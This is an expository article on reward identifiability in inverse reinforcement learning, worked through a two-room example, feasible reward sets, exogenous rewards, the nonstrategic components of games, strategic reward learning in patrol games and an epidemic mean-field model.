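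The log-policy is good enough for comparing policies in the same environment. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that it gives the correct difference in total payoff between any two of them. For example, starting from A, staying there forever is worth 4 under the original payoffs and moving at every step is worth 0. Under the log-policy, they are worth −0.11 and −4.11. The difference is still 4 because shaping shifts the value of both policies equally.

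### Inequalities from an exactly optimal agent

The behaviour of an exactly optimal agent does not show how much better its chosen action is than the others. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* works out what can be inferred from that behaviour when the payoff R(s) depends only on the state and the policy takes one action in each state.

Write R and V as lists with one entry per state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The value of the observed policy satisfies V = R + γPV, so

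V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

The observed policy is optimal if no other action has a higher action value in any state. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points to the step that simplifies this condition: R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the observed action must lead to states that are at least as valuable on average, or PV ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

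(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every action a.

In the two rooms, the agent stays in A and moves from B, so it is always in A at the next step. Its values are V(A) = R(A)/(1 − 0.5) = 2R(A) and V(B) = R(B) + 0.5 × 2R(A) = R(A) + R(B). The alternative in either room leads to B, so both rooms give the same condition:

2R(A) ≥ R(A) + R(B), or R(A) ≥ R(B).

That is everything the behaviour shows. The payoffs could be 2 and 0, or 2 and 1.99, or equal.

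A softmax agent with payoffs of this kind reveals far more. Its two rooms differ in value by R(A) − R(B), so in either room the log odds of it going to A are γ(R(A) − R(B))/λ. The softmax agent with a payoff of 2 for being in A goes there 73% of the time. An observer who knows that λ = 1 can calculate R(A) − R(B) = log(0.73/0.27)/0.5 ≈ 2. On a graph with axes R(A) and R(B), the payoffs consistent with the softmax agent's policy form a line, whereas those consistent with the exactly optimal agent's policy fill half the plane.

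Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the many payoff functions that satisfy their inequality, the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If payoffs in the two rooms can range from −1 to 1, this rule assigns 1 to A and −1 to B. The behaviour is equally consistent with 0.1 for A and 0 for B, so the values 1 and −1 come from the rule and the range.

### The feasible reward set

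Later algorithms used other rules, such as maximum entropy, to choose among the candidates. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli instead estimate the whole set of payoff functions that make the observed policy optimal, which they call the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea of this set to Ng and Russell, and its explicit definition to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues.

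The set has a simple description when payoffs may depend on actions as well as states. An action that an exactly optimal agent takes has Q(s,a) = V(s). An action it never takes may fall short of V(s) by any amount. Call this shortfall d(s,a). A payoff function is feasible if and only if, for some function V of the state and some shortfalls,

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − d(s,a),

where d(s,a) is zero for the actions the agent takes and zero or positive for the others. Metelli and colleagues use the equivalent formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

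The softmax formula has the same form, with −λ log π(a|s) in place of d(s,a). Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour because the observer can calculate the shortfall of every action from how often a softmax agent takes it, whereas for an exactly optimal agent the observer knows only that the shortfalls are not negative.

It also explains why an observer could not distinguish the two exactly optimal agents in the two rooms. For both, staying in B falls short of the best action by 1. Leaving A falls short by 3 for the agent with a payoff for staying in A, and by 1 for the agent with a payoff for being there. Neither ever leaves A, so this difference never appears in their behaviour. The feasible set also has its own trivial member, a payoff function that gives 1 for whatever the agent was seen to do and 0 for anything else.

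Noise is informative only if the observer has the right model of it. Metelli and colleagues point out that when an agent is exactly optimal, an observer can learn from which actions it takes, but not from how often it takes them. If it takes two actions in the same state, both must be optimal, even if it takes one of them 99% of the time. An observer who mistook a softmax agent for an exactly optimal one would eventually see it take every action, set every shortfall to zero, and conclude that it had no preferences.

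The noise must also be large enough to measure. With λ = 0.1, the softmax agent with a payoff for staying in A would leave A about once in ten trillion visits. Nobody could estimate that frequency, so in practice a nearly perfect agent reveals no more about its payoffs than a perfect one.

Estimating the feasible set also requires an accurate model of the environment. Metelli and colleagues consider an observer who can sample the environment and the agent's choice in any state. They require every payoff function in the true set to be close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of steps in the task, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. An observer who samples every state and action equally often needs close to this minimum number.

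Metelli and colleagues also found that restricting the payoff function can make the estimated set of feasible payoffs sensitive to small errors. Suppose an agent's chosen action leads to state X with probability 50.1% and otherwise to Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 50%. If payoffs depend only on the state, the choice shows that X pays at least as much as Y. An observer who estimated the first probability as 49.9% would conclude the opposite, however large the true difference between X and Y. If payoffs may also depend on the action, the same error changes the feasible set only slightly, because a tiny payoff for the action itself can make up for it. Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors always have small effects when payoffs are unrestricted, and construct counterexamples for payoffs that depend only on the state and for payoffs that must stay the same over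 time.

### Quadratic payoffs behind a linear rule

In many control problems, the states and actions are continuous. Let s be how many degrees too warm a room is, and let a be the controller's change to the temperature, so that the next state is s + a plus a random disturbance. The observer sees that the controller corrects half of the error on average, so a = −s/2 with some scatter.

Cao and colleagues work out which quadratic payoff functions lead to a rule of this kind, a question that goes back to Kalman. In their one-dimensional model, the softmax agent's action follows a normal distribution with mean k₁s + k₂ and variance λk₃. The consistent quadratic payoffs are, up to a constant,

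r(s,a) = −(a − k₁s − k₂)²/(2k₃) + v(s) − γE[v(s')], with v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀.

A quadratic payoff function has six coefficients, for s², sa, a², s, a and the constant. The policy determines the three numbers k₁, k₂ and k₃, which leaves the three coefficients β₂, β₁ and β₀ free. Assuming a quadratic payoff therefore reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary function v to three numbers.

With γ = 0.5 and k₃ = 1/4, the controller corrects half of the error, with the same scatter, under each of the following payoff functions.

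| Value function, up to a constant | Payoff function | What the controller gains from |
|---|---|---|
| −2s² | −1.5s² − a² | a comfortable room and small adjustments |
| 0 | −2(a + s/2)² | following the rule, whatever the temperature |
| 2s² | 0.5s² − 4sa − 3a² | errors, and correcting them |

A controller with the last payoff function receives a higher total payoff when the room starts at the wrong temperature, because correcting a large error yields more than correcting a small one. Its behaviour does not reveal this. The rule is optimal for this controller because adding the discounted value of the next state, 0.5 × 2(s + a)², to the payoff gives 1.5s² − 2sa − 2a², which is largest at a = −s/2.

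If β₂ is too negative, the agent can increase its total payoff without limit by letting the error grow, so no best rule exists. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

The actions of an exactly optimal controller do not scatter, so its behaviour gives no information about k₃, which can be any positive number. This adds a fourth free coefficient. Engineers often narrow the choice by excluding linear terms and the product of s and a, and fixing the weight on a² at −1. In this example, that leaves only −1.5s² − a², up to a constant. The convention is not enough in larger problems. If the state has two components, a quadratic loss has three weights on the state, but a linear rule with one control variable has only two coefficients, so normally at least one weight stays free.

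### States and actions the observer never sees

The results so far assume that the observer knows what the agent does in every state. A real record covers only the states the agent reached, and an exactly optimal agent may reach very few. In the two-room example, an agent that starts in A stays there forever.

The agent's behaviour still places some limits on the payoffs in B, because the agent would leave A if B were good enough. Suppose the observer knew that the payoff in A is 2 for staying and 0 for leaving. Staying forever is then worth 4, and leaving is worth 0.5 × V(B), so V(B) can be at most 8. The payoff in B is therefore at most 4 per step for staying and at most 6 for moving back to A. Neither payoff has a lower limit. The payoff for staying in B might be far below the payoff for staying in A, or it might be twice as high, with the delay in getting there just enough to offset the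 difference.

When the agent's actions in some states are missing, an observer cannot find the feasible set exactly, even from an unlimited record. *Offline Inverse RL* proposes instead estimating one set contained in the feasible set and another that contains it. The observer can then be certain that every payoff function in the smaller set is consistent with the agent's behaviour and that none outside the larger set is. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that no tighter pair can be learned from such data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who are not optimal.

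A softmax agent tries every action eventually, but a finite record may not include the rare ones. If the agent has never left A in 100 visits, the estimated frequency of leaving is zero, and the log-policy formula assigns leaving a payoff of minus infinity. The observer can reasonably conclude only that the true frequency is probably below 3%. With λ = 1, a frequency below 3% means the action value of staying exceeds that of leaving by at least about 3.5. To avoid the problem, van der Laan and colleagues assume that no action's probability falls below some fixed positive level.

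Some states remain out of reach however long the record is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identification result for softmax agents to cover these states, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and possibly infinitely many states and actions. They prove that two payoff functions produce the same distribution of recorded histories if and only if they differ by potential shaping and arbitrary changes on a null set, a set of states and actions that the agent encounters with probability zero. When states are continuous, a null set can lie among states the agent often visits. If the temperature of a room varies continuously, for example, the agent will almost surely never encounter exactly 20 degrees, so its payoff at that temperature could be anything.

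The null sets are the same for every softmax agent that starts from the same place. Whatever its payoffs, such an agent takes every available action with positive probability, so the states it can reach depend only on the environment and the starting point. An observer can therefore work out, before watching the agent, which payoffs will stay unknown.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar result for payoff functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as minutes of travel and dollars of toll. The combinations of weights that leave behaviour unchanged are the same whatever the true weights are. If no such combinations exist, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded histories, even if the agent rarely visits some states. Their error measure gives more importance to combinations of weights that affect behaviour more,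 so a combination that matters mainly in rarely visited states can remain far from its true value while the measured error is small.

Payoffs in states that the agent cannot reach can take any value, unless the observer assumes some link, such as shared features, to states that it can reach. Suppose the two rooms belong to a house with a third room, C, that has no door. The payoff for being in C could be a million or minus a million, and the agent would behave the same way. If someone later built a door from A to C, the observer could not tell from the earlier record whether the agent would go through it.

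## Payoff terms that the agent's choices cannot affect

An agent's behaviour cannot reveal payoffs that its choices don't affect. These include a payoff in a room without a door, which the agent never receives, and a payoff that it receives every day whatever it does.

A choice reveals only how the consequences of different actions compare, so any payoff that is the same for every action cancels out, as constants and time-dependent offsets do. Such a payoff can also vary randomly from day to day, and it can matter more to the agent than anything the agent controls.

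### Rain in the two rooms

Suppose each step in the two rooms is a day, and the agent loses 3 on every rainy day, whichever room it is in and whatever it does. The probability of rain is 60% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day. The state is now the room and the day's weather.

Let W be the total discounted payoff that the agent expects from the rain alone. With γ = 0.5,

W(rain) = −3 + 0.5 × (0.6 × W(rain) + 0.4 × W(dry)),

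W(dry) = 0 + 0.5 × (0.2 × W(rain) + 0.8 × W(dry)).

The solution is W(rain) = −4.5 and W(dry) = −0.75. These amounts are the same for every plan, so we can add them to the old action values.

| Room | Action | Q without the rain cost | Q on a dry day | Q on a rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 4 | 3.25 | −0.5 |
| A | move | 1 | 0.25 | −3.5 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.25 | −3.5 |
| B | move | 2 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

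In any weather, staying is better by 3 in A and moving is better by 1 in B, so the exactly optimal agent behaves as before. So does the softmax agent, whose choice frequencies depend only on these differences. An agent that gained 3 from every rainy day would also behave this way. An agent that acts the same in all weathers may therefore be indifferent to rain, dislike it or like it.

The rain cost is a form of potential shaping. With Φ(rain) = 4.5 and Φ(dry) = 0.75, the shaping term γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) is −3 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one. The rain cost can be written this way only because the agent cannot influence the weather. The 1999 theorem covers only additions that are safe under every transition rule, including rules that let the agent control the rain, so it excludes the rain cost.

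### When a payoff splits in two

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives general conditions for this cancellation. In one example, the controller of a mobile phone network receives a lower payoff when more users have slow connections. Much of that payoff depends on how many customers are online and on atmospheric conditions, so a learning algorithm needs many trials to estimate the effect of its own actions.

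They divide the state into a part x, such as the weather, and a remainder e, such as the room. Their result needs two conditions:

- The actions and e do not influence x, so that p(e',x'|e,x,a) = p(x'|x) p(e'|e,x,a). The part x is then an exogenous state.
- The payoff is a sum r(e,x,a) = r₁(x) + r₂(e,x,a), in which the first term depends only on x.

The value function then splits in the same way, into V₁(x) + V₂(e,x), and any policy that is optimal for r₂ alone is optimal for the whole payoff. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, r₁(x) is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best. With more steps left, the discounted expected value of V₁(x') is also the same for every action, because neither the action nor e affects the probability of each x'.

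The exogenous state can still influence behaviour, because r₂ may depend on x and x may affect what happens to e. For example, rain might flood the passage between the rooms. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) assumes that each part of the state develops independently of the other. This stricter condition would rule out the flood.

A designer who knows the payoff can remove r₁, the exogenous part, to speed up learning. This usually helps, but Dietterich and colleagues show that it can slow learning if r₁ tends to be high when the rest of the payoff is low, because the two then partly cancel each other's fluctuations.

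An observer who does not know the payoff needs only the first condition. If x is exogenous, the observer can add any function of x to any candidate payoff function without changing the behaviour it predicts. The observer can test this condition because it concerns only the environment. Dietterich and colleagues search recorded transitions for parts of the state whose next value, given their current value, does not depend on the action or the rest of the state.

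### What breaks the cancellation

The rain penalty no longer cancels out if it depends on the action. Suppose the passage between the rooms is outdoors, so the agent loses 3 only when it moves on a rainy day. In B on a rainy day, moving is worth −3 + 2 = −1 and waiting for a dry day is worth about 0.57, so the agent waits. An observer who knows the other payoffs can conclude that moving in the rain lowers the agent's payoff by at least 1.43.

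Even this does not reveal whether the agent dislikes rainy days. An agent that gains 3 by staying indoors when it rains would behave the same way, because on rainy days its payoff for each action differs from the first agent's by 3. Behaviour reveals only how rain changes the payoff from staying relative to moving.

The cancellation also fails if the agent gains some control over the weather. Suppose rain has its original effect on the payoff, and each room has a button that guarantees a dry day tomorrow but lowers the agent's payoff by 1. An agent that loses 3 on each rainy day will press the button whenever it rains, while one that likes rain or doesn't care never will. Pressing the button on a rainy day shows that the agent loses at least 2.67 per rainy day.

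People have no such button, but they can move to a drier city, and a record that includes such moves contains evidence about how much they mind the rain. Similarly, an agent that can end the episode can escape the rain.

### Games and the nonstrategic component

In a game, the other players' actions can be like the weather, something a player's choice does not affect. Consider a finite game in which all players choose an action at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own action. Because the choices are simultaneous, a player cannot affect what the others do, so any part of the player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions cancels when the player's own actions are compared.

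*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls this part the nonstrategic component. The paper illustrates it with the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If both go to event O, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both go to event F, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. Both get 0 if they go to different events. If the first person receives an extra 1 whenever the second goes to O, the first person's payoff in that case rises from 3 to 4 for going to O and from 0 to 1 for going to F. The difference is still 3, so the first person's incentives and the game's equilibria stay the same.

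To find a player's nonstrategic component, take each combination of the others' actions and average the player's payoffs over the player's own actions. Candogan and colleagues prove that what remains after subtracting these averages splits in exactly one way into two further components:

- In the potential component, the players' incentives are aligned. Whenever a player switches actions, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players. (This function is also called a potential, but it is not the Φ of potential shaping.)
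- In the harmonic component, the incentives go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

If two players have h actions each, their payoff tables contain 2h² numbers. Of these, 2h belong to the nonstrategic component, h² − 1 to the potential component and (h − 1)² to the harmonic component. With two actions each, the split is 4, 3 and 1, so the nonstrategic component, which has no effect on how the game is played, makes up half of the total. Its share falls to a tenth when each player has ten actions.

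Researchers who study only behaviour can therefore ignore the nonstrategic component. For example, *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) measures how close a game is to having only aligned incentives, and its measure excludes the nonstrategic component.

### A prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

The nonstrategic component can matter more to the players than the rest of the payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. We can then subtract 4 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates.

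| Player's action | Opponent's action | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 0 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, a player gains 2 by defecting if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. Exactly optimal players therefore defect in both, and softmax players defect equally often in both. But in the original game, mutual defection gives each player 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3. In the new game, mutual cooperation would give each player −1 and mutual defection gives each 1, the highest payoff in the game, so there is no longer a dilemma.

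The 4 in this example is the average of 3 and 5, so subtracting it removes the nonstrategic component for the case in which the opponent cooperates. The original game has no harmonic component. The players' incentives match a shared function that is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. The conflict between individual and common interest therefore comes entirely from the nonstrategic component, which has no effect on behaviour.

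Candogan and colleagues show a similar result for any game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Changing only the nonstrategic component can make the equilibria of this kind exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for all the others. Changing the nonstrategic component can also have the opposite effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding 100 to each player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates makes mutual defection far worse for both players than mutual cooperation, and both still defect.

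Equilibrium play cannot show whether the outcome is good for the players. Suppose two rival firms advertise heavily. Each firm's advertising may take customers from the other, in which case both might be better off if they stopped, or it may bring new customers to both. If the effect on the rival does not depend on what the rival does, the firms' advertising budgets are consistent with either possibility. Similarly, one person in an epidemic has almost no effect on the total number of infections, so people's precautions do not reveal how much that total matters to them in itself.

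A program that imitates how people play the prisoner's dilemma can use either version of the payoffs, but a regulator deciding whether to limit advertising needs to know which version is correct.

The ambiguity shrinks if the opponent responds to what the player does. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is repeated with γ = 0.9, against an opponent who cooperates until the player defects and then defects forever. With the original payoffs, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and always defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the player cooperates. With the new payoffs, the two strategies are worth −10 and 10, so the player defects. The player's choices now affect the opponent's future actions, so the player's behaviour depends on what the opponent's cooperation is worth to the player.

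### What one equilibrium reveals

An observer of a simultaneous game will not learn the nonstrategic component of the payoffs, and usually much more stays unknown. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a game in which two hunters each hunt either a stag or a hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt the hare, and 0 if they choose differently. The game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt the hare.

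Suppose an observer sees two exactly optimal players hunt the stag together. This shows that hunting the stag is at least as good for each player as hunting the hare when the other hunts the stag. It doesn't show what either would do if the other hunted the hare. Hunting the stag could be better in that case too, and then there would be no second equilibrium in which both hunt the hare, so the observer can't tell what kind of game the players are in.

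Softmax players reveal more, because each of them sometimes faces an opponent who hunts the hare. If the first player chooses action a with probability μ(a) and the second chooses b with probability ν(b), then

λ log( μ(a) / μ(a') ) = Σ ν(b) [r(a,b) − r(a',b)], where the sum runs over the second player's actions b.

The observer knows the left-hand side, but the right-hand side is an average over the opponent's actions, so the observer learns this average and not its separate terms.

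In Freihaut and Ramponi's numerical example, the players have noise scales of 2 and 1 and hunt the stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of the stag when the other player hunts the stag, and y the advantage of the hare when the other hunts the hare. An observer who assumes that both players have the same payoffs gets two equations:

0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.5 and 0.78x − 0.22y ≈ 2.1.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true differences. The observer could recover them because it assumed that both players had the same payoffs, and because the players' different noise scales meant that each faced a different mixture of actions. The payoff levels remain unknown, since a stag could be worth 3 against 0 or 103 against 100.

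Without such assumptions, the shortfall grows quickly with the size of the game. If each player has 10 actions, a player's payoff table has 100 numbers and the player's choice frequencies supply only 9, which leaves 91 missing. The nonstrategic component accounts for 10 of these. The other 81 affect how the player would behave against different opponents, but an observer cannot recover them from one equilibrium. An observer who saw the player face 10 sufficiently different mixtures of the opponent's actions could recover all 90 numbers that affect behaviour.

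Freihaut and Ramponi also found a case in which the nonstrategic component can be recovered. Suppose the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the first player's payoff is a sum f(a) + g(b) of a term for each player's action. The term g(b) is nonstrategic for the first player, so the first player's choices provide no information about it. But the second player chooses b and has −g(b) in their payoff, so an observer can infer g up to a constant from the second player's choices. The observer can then identify the whole payoff function up to a constant, if they are right that the game is zero-sum.

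### Exact and strategic identification

Someone who wants to play well against an opponent may not need the opponent's full payoff function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a game in which a leader commits to a policy, possibly a random one, and a follower then responds. For example, rangers choose how to patrol a park, and poachers then choose where to hunt. The follower is a softmax agent with a known noise scale, and its payoff is a weighted sum of known features.

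Exact identification means recovering the follower's payoff function. Strategic identification requires only that the inferred payoff function lead the leader to a nearly optimal policy. For this, the leader needs to know only how the follower's payoffs from different actions compare under each of the leader's actions. The nonstrategic component of the follower's payoff doesn't affect these comparisons, so rangers can plan the best possible patrols without knowing how well off the poachers are.

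But if the leader never varies its policy, even strategic identification can fail. Bergerault and colleagues prove this with a pair of games. In a simple version, the leader has two actions and has always played each half the time. The follower chooses between options 1 and 2, and the leader receives 1 if the follower picks option 1. Let q be the probability that the leader plays its first action. The follower's average payoff from option 1 exceeds its average payoff from option 2 by q − 0.5 in one game and by 0.5 − q in the other.

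At q = 0.5, the follower is indifferent in both games and picks each option half the time, so a record of its choices can't show which game it is playing, however long the record is. Yet the leader should set q to 1 in the first game and to 0 in the second. If the noise scale is 0.1, the right choice makes the follower pick option 1 about 99% of the time, and the wrong choice less than 1%. No method that relies only on this record is guaranteed to do well in both games. A few rounds with a different q would show which game the follower is playing.

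Bergerault and colleagues therefore propose that the leader should experiment. After each response, their algorithm re-estimates the follower's payoff and chooses the policy whose response it expects to be most informative. They prove that the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their guarantee requires an initial exploration phase, whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the follower's payoffs relative to its noise.

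Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules and poachers among 23 locations. The algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned from rangers who were already playing an equilibrium. Its lead over the best of these was small on the rangers' original objective, but clearer when the researchers used the inferred payoffs to plan patrols for ten new objectives, such as protecting different parts of the park.

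The poachers in this test were designed as softmax agents, and their payoffs had only three unknown weights. With 23 locations to compare, even a single fixed patrol policy would normally be enough to determine the weights eventually. The park experiment is therefore evidence that varying the policy speeds up learning, not that learning requires it.

A second, artificial experiment was closer to the problem in the proof. Only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's payoffs, so the follower's responses to the others contained no information. The algorithm quickly found the informative action. Leaders who picked policies at random learned slowly and fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

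## An epidemic model in which part of the payoff could not be recovered

People's precautions in an epidemic should reveal something about how much they mind catching the disease and how much they mind staying at home, though not how much the total number of infections matters to them. In *Nash Neural Networks*, Molina, Schnyder and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the payoff terms for infection and for staying at home from a simulated population. A neural network trained on behaviour alone recovered the term for staying at home but not the term for infection, even though avoiding infection is the only reason anyone in the simulation stays at home.

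### The epidemic and the individual

At any time, a share s of the population is susceptible, a share i is infected, and the rest have recovered or died. The shares change according to

ds/dt = −k s i and di/dt = k s i − i.

The unit of time is the average length of an infection. Social activity, k, is the number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Without precautions, k has its natural value κ*, and people lower k by keeping their distance from each other.

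One individual can choose a personal level of activity κ that differs from the population's k. Let ψ_s and ψ_i be the probabilities that this individual is susceptible or infected. They follow

dψ_s/dt = −κ ψ_s i and dψ_i/dt = κ ψ_s i − ψ_i.

The i in these equations is still the population's, because the individual catches the disease from other people. The individual's payoff per unit of time is

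r = −αψ_i − β(κ − κ*)².

The first term is the loss from being infected, including the risk of death. The second is the loss from distancing, which grows with the square of the change in activity. The individual maximises the total payoff up to a final time t_f, without discounting.

Everyone in the model is identical, so in a Nash equilibrium everyone chooses the same activity. Then κ = k, ψ_s = s and ψ_i = i. The model is a mean-field game, in which each of very many players responds only to the population as a whole.

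### Costates and the best level of activity

Going out more lowers the cost of distancing now but raises the risk of illness later. To compare the two, control theorists use costates, which measure the marginal value to the agent of a small change in its state. This model has one costate for each probability. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, interpret λ_s as the expected value of being susceptible from now on, and λ_i as that of being infected. (In earlier sections, λ was the noise scale, but the individual here is exactly optimal and has no noise.)

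Raising κ by a small amount raises the rate of infection by ψ_s i times that amount, and each infection replaces the value λ_s with the lower value λ_i. At the best κ, this loss exactly balances the saving in distancing cost:

2β(κ* − κ) = ψ_s i (λ_s − λ_i).

The exactly optimal agent in the two rooms chose between two separate actions, so its choices revealed only inequalities. In the epidemic model, κ can take any value in a range, so the best choice yields an equation.

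The costates themselves change according to

dλ_s/dt = κ i (λ_s − λ_i) and dλ_i/dt = α + λ_i.

If nothing after t_f matters to the individual, both costates are zero at t_f. The costate for infection is then λ_i = −α(1 − exp(t − t_f)). It is almost exactly −α until shortly before t_f, because an infection lasts one unit of time on average and reduces the payoff by α per unit of time.

### Training on behaviour, with and without the costates' dynamics

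Molina and colleagues assumed the observer knows how the disease spreads but not what people's payoffs are. They used a neural network to represent the payoff as an unknown function of s, i, ψ_s, ψ_i and κ. The program combines this function with the equations of the epidemic and the costates, and solves for the κ at which the marginal gain from more activity is zero. It also calculates how fast the costates should change if the candidate payoff is right. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the data, which never include the payoff.

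The data came from three simulated epidemics with infection costs α of 100, 200 and 400. In all three, β was 1 and κ* was 4. The researchers used only the part of each epidemic in which at least 0.1% of the population was infected. The simulation also produced the costates, and the network received them as inputs.

The researchers trained the network in two ways. The first compared only the predicted and actual values of κ. The second also compared how fast the costates changed.

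Training on κ alone recovered the distancing cost well for α = 200 and α = 400. The network's payoff had a quadratic shape with its maximum near κ = 4 and the correct coefficient of 1, even at activity levels not in the training data. For α = 100, people hardly changed their behaviour, so the data covered only activity between about 3.5 and 4. From these data, the network found a curve that bent in the right direction and had the right order of magnitude.

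The network did not recover the infection cost. Its prediction for the rate of change of λ_i was off by a nearly constant amount, about α. Its prediction for λ_s was accurate, which Molina and colleagues attribute to the true payoff not depending on ψ_s. But the fit did not constrain how the payoff depended on ψ_s or ψ_i, because adding any function of s, i, ψ_s and ψ_i to the payoff would not change the predicted κ. The learned dependence appears to have stayed near zero, which happened to be right for ψ_s but wrong for ψ_i.

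The network recovered both costs when the costates' rates of change were included. The payoff now fell in a straight line as ψ_i rose, with a slope close to −α, but only within the range of the training data. The fit to the distancing cost looked slightly worse than before, especially for α = 400. Molina and colleagues attribute this to training for the same 120,000 steps on a harder task.

### Payoffs that depend only on the population

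Neither form of training would have revealed a payoff term that, like the nonstrategic component of a game, depends only on what others do. Suppose people were also distressed by other people's infections, which would add a term −ci to the payoff. In equilibrium, i and ψ_i are always equal, so −ci and −cψ_i would have the same value at every moment, but only −cψ_i would give anyone a reason to stay at home.

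Molina and colleagues explain this by analogy with physics. A mechanical system follows a path that makes the integral of a function called the Lagrangian stationary, meaning that small changes to the path do not change the integral to first order. The Lagrangian is not unique. If G is any function of time and position, adding its rate of change along the path, dG/dt, to the Lagrangian changes the integral only by the difference between G at the end and G at the start, so the equations of motion stay the same. Constantin Carathéodory called two problems equivalent if their Lagrangians differ in this way, as Torres (2002) notes in *Carathéodory-Equivalence, Noether Theorems, and Tonelli Full-Regularity in the Calculus of Variations*.

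In the epidemic model, the Lagrangian is

r + λ·(F − dψ/dt),

where ψ and λ stand for the pairs (ψ_s, ψ_i) and (λ_s, λ_i), and F is the pair of rates at which ψ_s and ψ_i change. If G depended on ψ, then dG/dt would contain dψ/dt, which neither r nor F may contain. Molina and colleagues conclude that G can depend only on time and the state of the population. They therefore did not compare the network's payoff with the true payoff directly, but compared differences, such as the payoff at κ minus the payoff at κ*.

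Concern for others can affect behaviour if people know they are infected, because an infected person influences whether their contacts fall ill. In *The theory of epidemics with altruism*, Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues (2026) find that it is rational for infected people to keep their distance only if they have a minimum level of altruism, which can be as low as valuing one's own life as much as the lives of 100,000 others. An observer who saw infected people stay at home for no benefit to themselves could therefore infer that they cared at least a little about others.

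### How the infection cost shapes behaviour

There was a different reason why the infection cost could not be recovered. Molina and colleagues write that it cannot be learned from the chosen activity because it does not couple directly to the control variable κ. This is true of their first form of training, in which the network received the costates as inputs. The condition for the best κ contains β, κ* and the costates but not α, so once the costates are given, any α fits equally well.

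But the costates depend on α, so behaviour does too. The three simulated populations differed only in α but behaved very differently. *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) later gave an exact solution to the same model, and the figures in this table follow from that solution.

| Infection cost α | Lowest activity κ | Peak share infected | Share never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
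| 0 | 4.0 | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 37% | 3% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 22% | 9% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 8% | 18% |

The exact solution also shows how to calculate the infection cost from behaviour. Let s_f be the share of people who are never infected. Someone who is susceptible now will still catch the disease with probability (s − s_f)/s, at a cost of α, so λ_s = −α(s − s_f)/s. Since λ_i = −α, the difference λ_s − λ_i is αs_f/s. Substituting this into the condition for the best κ, with ψ_s = s, gives

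κ = κ* − (α/β)(s_f/2) i.

People reduce their activity in proportion to the share of the population that is infected. An observer can see activity κ, the infected share i and eventually the share never infected, s_f, and can infer normal activity κ* from behaviour before the epidemic. In the simulation with α = 200, for example, activity at the peak is 1.98 below normal, 22.3% of people are infected, and 8.9% are never infected. The observer can therefore calculate α/β = 2 × 1.98/(0.089 × 0.223) ≈ 200 without using costates.

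The network's inputs included the costate λ_i, which was almost exactly −α throughout the epidemic, so anyone who knew the model could have read the infection cost α from them. The first form of training did not recover α because it left out the equation that connects λ_i to α.

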